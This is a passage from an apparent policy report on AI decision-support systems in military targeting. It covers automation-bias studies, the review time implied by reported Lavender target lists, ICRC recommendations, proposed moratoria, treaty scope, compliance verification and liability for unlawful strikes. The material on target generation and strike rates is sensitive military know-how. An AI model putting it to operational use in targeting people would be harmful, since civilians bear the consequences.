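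### Whether reviewers catch the errors

All of these duties depend on a reviewer's ability to recognise a bad recommendation. The ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for humanitarian and human rights law, examined whether reviewers can do this at two expert workshops in November 2022. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, wrote up the results with contributions from two ICRC staff, and the academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024) announced them.

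The report raises three main concerns. Users may be unable to tell why an opaque system produced an output, faster operations leave them less time to think, and automation bias inclines them to accept the output anyway. The report suggests limiting the tasks and contexts in which forces use an AI-DSS, placing special limits on systems that keep learning during use, and deliberately slowing some decisions. These are experts' views, not measurements, and the workshops took place before the war in Gaza.

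Experiments provide more direct evidence of automation bias, though little of it comes from armed forces. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people perform a simulated targeting task in a laboratory. Correct automated advice made them faster, while wrong advice made them less accurate. When the automation was usually reliable, wrong advice reduced accuracy more if the tool recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. This is a reason to show officers the underlying evidence as well as a ranked list of targets.

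Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

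In the largest study, Horowitz and Kahn (2024), whose work Dorsey (2025) cites in *Proportionality under Pressure*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a security scenario, with advice from a human or an AI system. None of the participants were soldiers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greatest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most.

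None of these studies tested serving officers reviewing real target lists in wartime, so the size of the effect in those conditions is unknown. The stakes might make officers more careful than laboratory volunteers, but fatigue and time pressure probably have the opposite effect, and the ICRC says the bias is particularly pronounced under stress.

In Recommendation 12 of its submission, the ICRC says every user should be trained on the specific system, including its weaknesses, the ways an enemy could deceive it and the user's own tendency to trust it. Exercises in realistic settings should follow. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that the depth of this training matters a great deal, since a short introductory course might leave officers knowing just enough to be overconfident. Skills can also fade. In a 2025 observational study of Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in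 about 28 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced AI assistance, and in about 22 per cent afterwards. Military analysts who rarely build a target file themselves could lose skill in the same way.

### How long a proper review would take

At the reported 20 seconds per name, reviewing the 37,000 names reportedly marked by Lavender would take about 206 hours. At 30 minutes per name, it would take 18,500 hours. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day would finish the first review in about two hours and the second in 18 and a half days. The law sets no minimum review time, and the 30 minutes is only an illustration.

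Whether the longer review is feasible in Wolf's sense depends on how many errors it would catch. Suppose that 10 per cent of the names are wrong and the longer review finds half of those errors. It would remove 1,850 people from the list, and each removal would take about ten extra hours of work. If it found only one error in ten, each removal would take about 49 hours. Either is a small amount of work to avoid bombing a civilian's home, although an army short of analysts in the first days of a war would have to choose which names to review first.

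Other forces are planning for a similar pace. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of recent operations, and that Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated 2,000 of them. They also cite reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. The table shows how many reviewers would need to be on duty at all times to keep up.

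| Pace | Reviewers on duty at 20 seconds per target | Reviewers on duty at 30 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 targets in 96 hours | 1 | about 26 |
| 3,000 targets a day | 1 | about 63 |
| 1,000 targets an hour | 6 | 500 |

A large military could staff the first two rows even with three shifts a day. At those rates, reviews lasting only a few seconds would reflect its choices about staffing and priorities more than the demands of war. The last row would be much harder to staff, and reviewers would also compete for the drones and informants needed to check the names.

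In recommendation 15, the ICRC says forces should consider how to keep "tactical patience", the established practice of holding back to observe and think before acting. They might deliberately slow down at certain points. Delay does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but it is a bigger problem in counterfire, when an army shoots back at artillery that may move within minutes. Extra time does not guarantee a correct decision; reviewers also need a reason to doubt their first theory. In August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed a car for about eight hours, and analysts kept interpreting what they saw as signs of a planned attack. The drone strike on the car killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

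### The case for these tools

Many military lawyers think AI-DSS raise fewer new legal problems than the critics claim. Wolf quotes one of them, Michael Schmitt, as saying that "an analyst could perform the same task manually", though usually more slowly and less comprehensively. Israel argues that its officers verify targets as they would without AI. On this view, the human who approves the strike has the same duties as before, and a bad decision is unlawful for the same reasons. According to the Lieber Institute's analysis of US Army counterfire, legality likewise depends on whether forces can maintain distinction and proportionality at speed and scale.

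The legal point is correct, but the old checks may still be insufficient. If analysts used to start with suspects against whom colleagues had already gathered evidence, few of the names they checked would have been civilians. Software that searches a whole population may give them many more civilians. If 5 per cent of the people on the first kind of list are civilians, a check that catches half of them reduces the civilian share of the remaining names to under 3 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent in the earlier example of a population-wide search.

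Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, question how much the final human decision can achieve. Their case study is Israel's reported use of these systems since October 2023. They argue that AI-DSS help identify, select and nominate targets, and can therefore constrain human involvement well before the commander decides. An officer can reject a name on the list but cannot see the alternatives that the software left out. Accounts of how far this happened in Gaza are disputed. The argument is still a convincing description of the risk, and it suggests placing human checks earlier in the process as well as at the end.

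Better information can also protect civilians. The ICRC accepts that AI-DSS may help commanders comply with the law, and under recommendation 8 states and developers should consider designing some of them specifically to do so. Such tools could track where civilians gather, recognise the emblems of hospitals and warn a pilot that people have entered the target area. They need data on how civilians live and move, which armies have traditionally collected less carefully than data on the enemy. These tools would also change what the law requires, because a force that can compare every target with a recent satellite image in seconds can hardly claim that the check is unfeasible.

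Actual wars have produced little evidence of such benefits. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts proponents' promises of greater accuracy with reports from Gaza that AI-DSS can make unlawful harm worse in certain circumstances. Unaided humans also make grave mistakes, as in Kabul. A fair test would therefore compare humans using the tool with humans working without it, but no military has published such a comparison.

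### More lawful targets and total harm

A tool can make each strike safer and still increase the number of civilians killed. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes that kill four civilians each on average, 400 in all. With an AI-DSS it finds better aim points and halves the average to two, but it also finds three times as many lawful targets. The 300 strikes then kill 600 civilians. Total harm rises whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the harm per strike falls. Israel's announced pace of attack in late 2023 was about 3.6 times that of 2014, although software was not the only reason. At that pace, the average harm per strike would have had to fall by about 72 per cent to keep the daily toll the same.

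All 300 strikes might be lawful, because the proportionality rule applies to each attack and sets no limit for a whole war. Defenders of the tools can argue that, depending on the war, more strikes may end it sooner or replace cruder attacks that would have killed more people. The additional targets are likely to be less important than the ones a force would have found anyway, such as junior fighters instead of commanders. A smaller military advantage justifies less civilian harm, so an honest proportionality assessment, unlike a fixed casualty limit, should reject a growing share of strikes as the list gets longer.

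Forces need to examine the results of attacks to find out whether their tools reduce harm. Under the ICRC's recommendation 16, they should conduct after-action reviews that cover the reliability of the output, how users responded to it and what happened to civilians. They should also have a process for suspending a system with serious problems until they have modified, re-tested and re-reviewed it. These reviews depend on accurate casualty records. If a force records every man killed as a fighter, its statistics will not show which of them the software misidentified, and the false records may be used to train the next version. Dorsey recommends that forces also use reports from affected communities and work with non-governmental organisations, which may know who was in a building when it was hit.

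## Existing law or new rules: the proposals and the states' response

Most of the safeguards described so far are recommendations, and a state can ignore them without breaking any treaty. Governments, the ICRC and campaign groups disagree about whether international law should make some of them compulsory and whether armed forces should stop using the tools in the meantime.

### Relying on existing law

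In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom have long argued that existing IHL is enough. The argument applies at least as well to an AI-DSS, because a human still decides on each attack and the rules already bind that human. The US alternative to a treaty is a non-binding 2023 political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for testing, legal reviews and training to reduce automation bias.

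Supporters of this position can point out that the most serious allegations concern breaches of existing rules. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the Israeli army approved targets without making checks it could have made. The duty to verify already forbids this, and commanders who ignored that duty might also have ignored a new rule.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects that declarations about "responsible" AI are too abstract and can obscure states' existing obligations. The briefing asks states to spell out what compliance requires in practice. For example, it argues that an army that chooses a faster method of warfare cannot then cite lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks. States could adopt that reading in their military manuals without a treaty. But interpretation will not close every gap, because existing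 law does not specify what records an army must keep of an AI-assisted decision, and the United States denies that customary law obliges it to conduct Article 36 reviews.

### Guidance for the tools, a treaty for the weapons

The ICRC also starts from existing law, but would add legal instruments, guidance or policy where a particular use of AI needs them. Its 2025 submission contains its recommendations for AI-DSS.

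The ICRC wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those whose functioning and effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, and all those that target people. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within limits on time, area and number of attacks. The ICRC repeated its call for rules on these weapons in October, in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). In *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Spoljaric (2026) said more broadly that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should take the fighting beyond human control. Under the ICRC's broad reading of "method", this principle covers decision support, although the proposed treaty does not.

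Critics can fairly object that the ICRC reserves its strictest rules for the less common technology. Israel and the United States acknowledge using AI to help find targets on a large scale. Drones that strike independently have appeared only in some conflicts, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC answers that the form of any new rule should depend on how the system is used. A single rule for all AI-DSS would have to fit software that predicts fuel needs, software that advises on whom to detain and software that nominates people for attack.

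That is a good reason not to regulate every AI-DSS in one treaty, but a weaker reason not to adopt a binding rule for software that nominates targets. Parts of the ICRC's weapons proposal would also work for such software. For example, a limit on the number of attacks could become a limit on how many names one reviewer may approve in an hour.

### A halt until states agree on rules

*AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) called on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. It was written for Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty rule on legal reviews, four weeks into the war with Iran. The proposed rules would prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. States would have to make decisions traceable and disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. People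 would also have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. An enemy intelligence service is unlikely to honour that right, but governments could enforce it against the companies that hold the data.

Human Rights Watch also supports a moratorium, as does Stop Killer Robots, a campaign it co-founded that includes more than 300 organisations. Before lifting it, states would have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights. They would also have to keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, and require systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

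The two halts may differ in scope. Guyot and Moyes are concerned with systems that generate, identify or recommend targets, so a program that counts civilians around a target chosen by people could stay in use. Human Rights Watch would suspend any AI system used as "the basis for targeting decisions". Depending on how states read "basis", that suspension could also cover software that estimates civilian deaths, since commanders rely on such estimates when deciding whether to strike.

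A halt would constrain only the states that respect it. Their enemies could go on finding targets faster, and their own commanders might lose information that protects civilians. For example, the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left it because they fear Russia.

In reply to the point about civilians, Guyot and Moyes argue that the pattern so far is more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh harm in real wars. No military has published evidence that would refute them, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on armed forces. But nobody has shown that analysts without these tools make fewer mistakes either, which weakens the case for stopping every kind of target recommendation. A halt limited to software that nominates individual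 people would cover a system like the one the officers described but still let forces use image recognition to find missile launchers.

### Where a treaty on autonomous weapons would stop

Suppose an armed drone uses software to recognise fighters and attacks anyone the software marks. A treaty could ban the drone as an autonomous weapon. If the manufacturer adds a screen and an officer presses "approve" for every target within three seconds, the drone no longer acts without human intervention. The treaty then no longer applies, even though the people below are hardly any safer.

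Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in the SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain why the boundary between the two kinds of system is unclear. At the moment of attack, the difference depends more on how a force uses a system, connects it to weapons and organises its supervision than on the system itself. Without well-designed supervision, they write, a system like the Gospel could in effect automate targeting decisions while a human formally stays in control.

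Treaty drafters could address this by defining what counts as human intervention. A minimum review time would be simple to write, but an officer could let the time pass without reviewing the target. A better definition would treat a weapon as autonomous unless the person approving each attack has independent evidence about the target, the authority to refuse and enough time to use both. Tests with planted errors could show whether reviewers meet this standard, although states would still have to agree on a pass mark.

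Recommendation 10 of the ICRC's submission is that forces must not use an AI-DSS to produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that target people autonomously. Otherwise software could put a man on a list because of his phone records, and a drone could then find and kill him without anyone having examined the case. It is unclear whether "directly" would cover a system in which an officer approves a list of 1,000 names at once, which is technically a human step between the software and the drone, without judging any of the cases.

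The table applies the main proposals to four uses of AI.

| Use | Existing IHL | ICRC recommendations | Guyot and Moyes's halt | Treaty on autonomous weapons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software names a man, and an officer approves the strike in 20 seconds on that basis alone | Unlawful if the officer skipped feasible checks | Ruled out | Ruled out | Not covered |
| Software names a man, and analysts confirm his role from independent sources | Lawful if the attack meets the other rules | Acceptable after testing and review | Ruled out until rules exist | Not covered |
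| Software warns that civilians have entered the target area | Lawful | Encouraged | Allowed | Not covered |
| Software lists a man, and a drone finds and attacks him without further approval | Disputed | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out if the treaty bans weapons that target people |

### Checking whether states comply

Rules on targeting software would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot tell from a crater whether software or an analyst proposed the target. An army could also change a program's threshold after an inspection or keep a second copy elsewhere. A halt would be especially hard to verify, because investigators would have to prove that a force had used AI at all, relying mostly on leaks and whistleblowers.

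Procedural rules leave more evidence. Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common practices for testing, auditing, reporting and review after attacks, though it does not specify who would inspect them. Armies could log what the software recommended, which sources the reviewer opened, how long the review took and who approved the strike. Investigators could then read a random sample instead of every entry. If officers skipped a required check in one in 20 approvals, a sample of 59 records would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case.

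Armies will not hand over such records during a war. They could instead deposit a digital fingerprint of each record with a neutral body. The fingerprint would expose any later change to the record without revealing its contents. Investigators could also compare the records with satellite images of bomb damage to find strikes that the army had left out. Neither method would show whether an officer who opened a file had considered its contents.

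A rule can be useful even if compliance is hard to verify. No inspectors enforce the proportionality rule, but armies train their officers to follow it and courts can apply it. Still, states are more likely to accept a burdensome restriction if they can detect cheating, so record-keeping duties are a more realistic first step than a worldwide halt.

### What states have agreed so far

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the opportunities and challenges. The ICRC made its submission in response. The resolution covers decision support as part of military AI in general, but it sets no specific limits on targeting software.

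A second resolution, 80/58 of December 2025, called for informal exchanges, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. These also covered military AI in general, and Human Rights Watch's briefing for them was about decisions on the use of force. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the discussions as a new forum for global norms on military AI. States could discuss decision support at the exchanges, but they were not negotiating a treaty.

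Compared with decision-support systems, autonomous weapons have a longer diplomatic history and much wider support for action. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that most UN members backed a resolution on those weapons, not on decision support. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Before the parties' conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules.

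According to ABC News, when the conference ended on 21 November, states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed to making it binding. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the softer language, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The accord is to deal with lethal autonomous weapon systems, so it will not cover software whose recommendations a human approves unless the drafters define autonomy broadly.

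Blanchard and Bruun compare three ways states could address decision support. The first is to include it in these talks, where diplomats already have years of experience with questions of human control. But the talks avoid focusing on any particular technology, so they could miss problems specific to AI, and they would have to either cover only a small part of decision support or cover more of it in less depth. The second is a separate process, which would allow more depth but take time to set up, and its rules might contradict those for autonomous weapons. The third is to leave decision support to general discussions of military AI, which would preserve states' flexibility but probably produce only broad principles.

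Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process, draw on the lessons of the autonomous weapons debate and commission research on what that debate has neglected, such as mass data collection. These steps would oblige states to do very little, and critics could object that armies will deploy many more systems while diplomats choose a forum. Their comparison with autonomous weapons suggests, however, that rules copied from that debate would not address the main danger of an AI-DSS, which is that people rely on it too much. Both concerns are reasonable, and states could agree on record-keeping while they debate the rest.

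A group of willing states could also negotiate outside the convention. Canada and others did this with mines in the 1990s, after the convention had produced only modest limits. They quickly agreed on a strong treaty, but the largest military powers did not join. A treaty on targeting software that left out the United States, Israel, Russia and China would not bind some of the armies most likely to use such software.

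### Who answers for an unlawful strike

A state is responsible for violations of IHL by its armed forces and owes reparation for them. It cannot shift the blame to a program or its manufacturer. However, an honest and reasonable mistake may not be a violation. Even when there is a violation, victims have few ways to obtain reparation, because states usually enjoy immunity in foreign courts and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

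Criminal liability also requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch one knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An officer who sincerely believed a false recommendation may lack that intent or knowledge.

In 2009 a German colonel in Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers after an informant reported that only insurgents were nearby. The strike killed dozens of civilians. Prosecutors closed the case because the colonel had believed no civilians were there, and in 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim for compensation. An officer who trusted a targeting program could offer the same defence.

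The defence may be weaker for the senior commander who decides how a force will use the program. A junior officer who approves one name from a list that is 90 per cent accurate can believe that this particular man is a fighter. A commander who orders strikes on 1,000 such names without further checks knows that about 100 of them are probably wrong. Prosecutors could argue that this commander was practically certain that the order would lead to attacks on civilians. The argument is untested, and prosecutors would need records showing what the commander knew about the error rate.

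Commanders can also be liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not prevent or punish them. But this requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and there may be no crime if every officer in the chain honestly relied on the previous step. Blanchard and Bruun describe a related "many hands problem", in which designers, analysts and officers each contribute to the result. They say clear chains of command, audit trails and procedures for investigating incidents would help with decision support as well as autonomous weapons.

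The ICC's reach is also limited. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Rome Statute. The court asserts jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member, but Israel contests this. The court could try someone for the strike on the school in Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction, the Security Council referred the situation, or the suspect was a citizen of a member state.

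The court can try a supplier's managers but not the company itself. A manager is liable for helping with a crime if the help was "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and wanting to make money may not count as such a purpose. A manager who contributes to a group's crime can also be liable if they knew that the group intended to commit it. National courts may apply a less demanding test. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling chemicals to Iraq, which used them to make mustard gas.

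A supplier of targeting software may know more about its customer's conduct than a seller of chemicals does. If it hosts and updates the system during a war, it may be able to see how quickly officers approve targets and how often they reject them. Continuing the service after clear signs of unlawful attacks would be harder to defend than an ordinary sale. Under the UN's non-binding guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses. Human Rights Watch argues that they need to be especially careful in armed conflicts. Suppliers could write contracts that require audit logs and allow them to suspend the service.

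Suppliers have a more immediate reason to be careful, since the ICRC warns that technology companies and their staff can lose the protection from attack they normally have as civilians. A data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer the enemy a definite advantage. A company that hosts a targeting system could therefore put its buildings, and the civilian customers who share its servers, at risk even if every strike the system supports is lawful.
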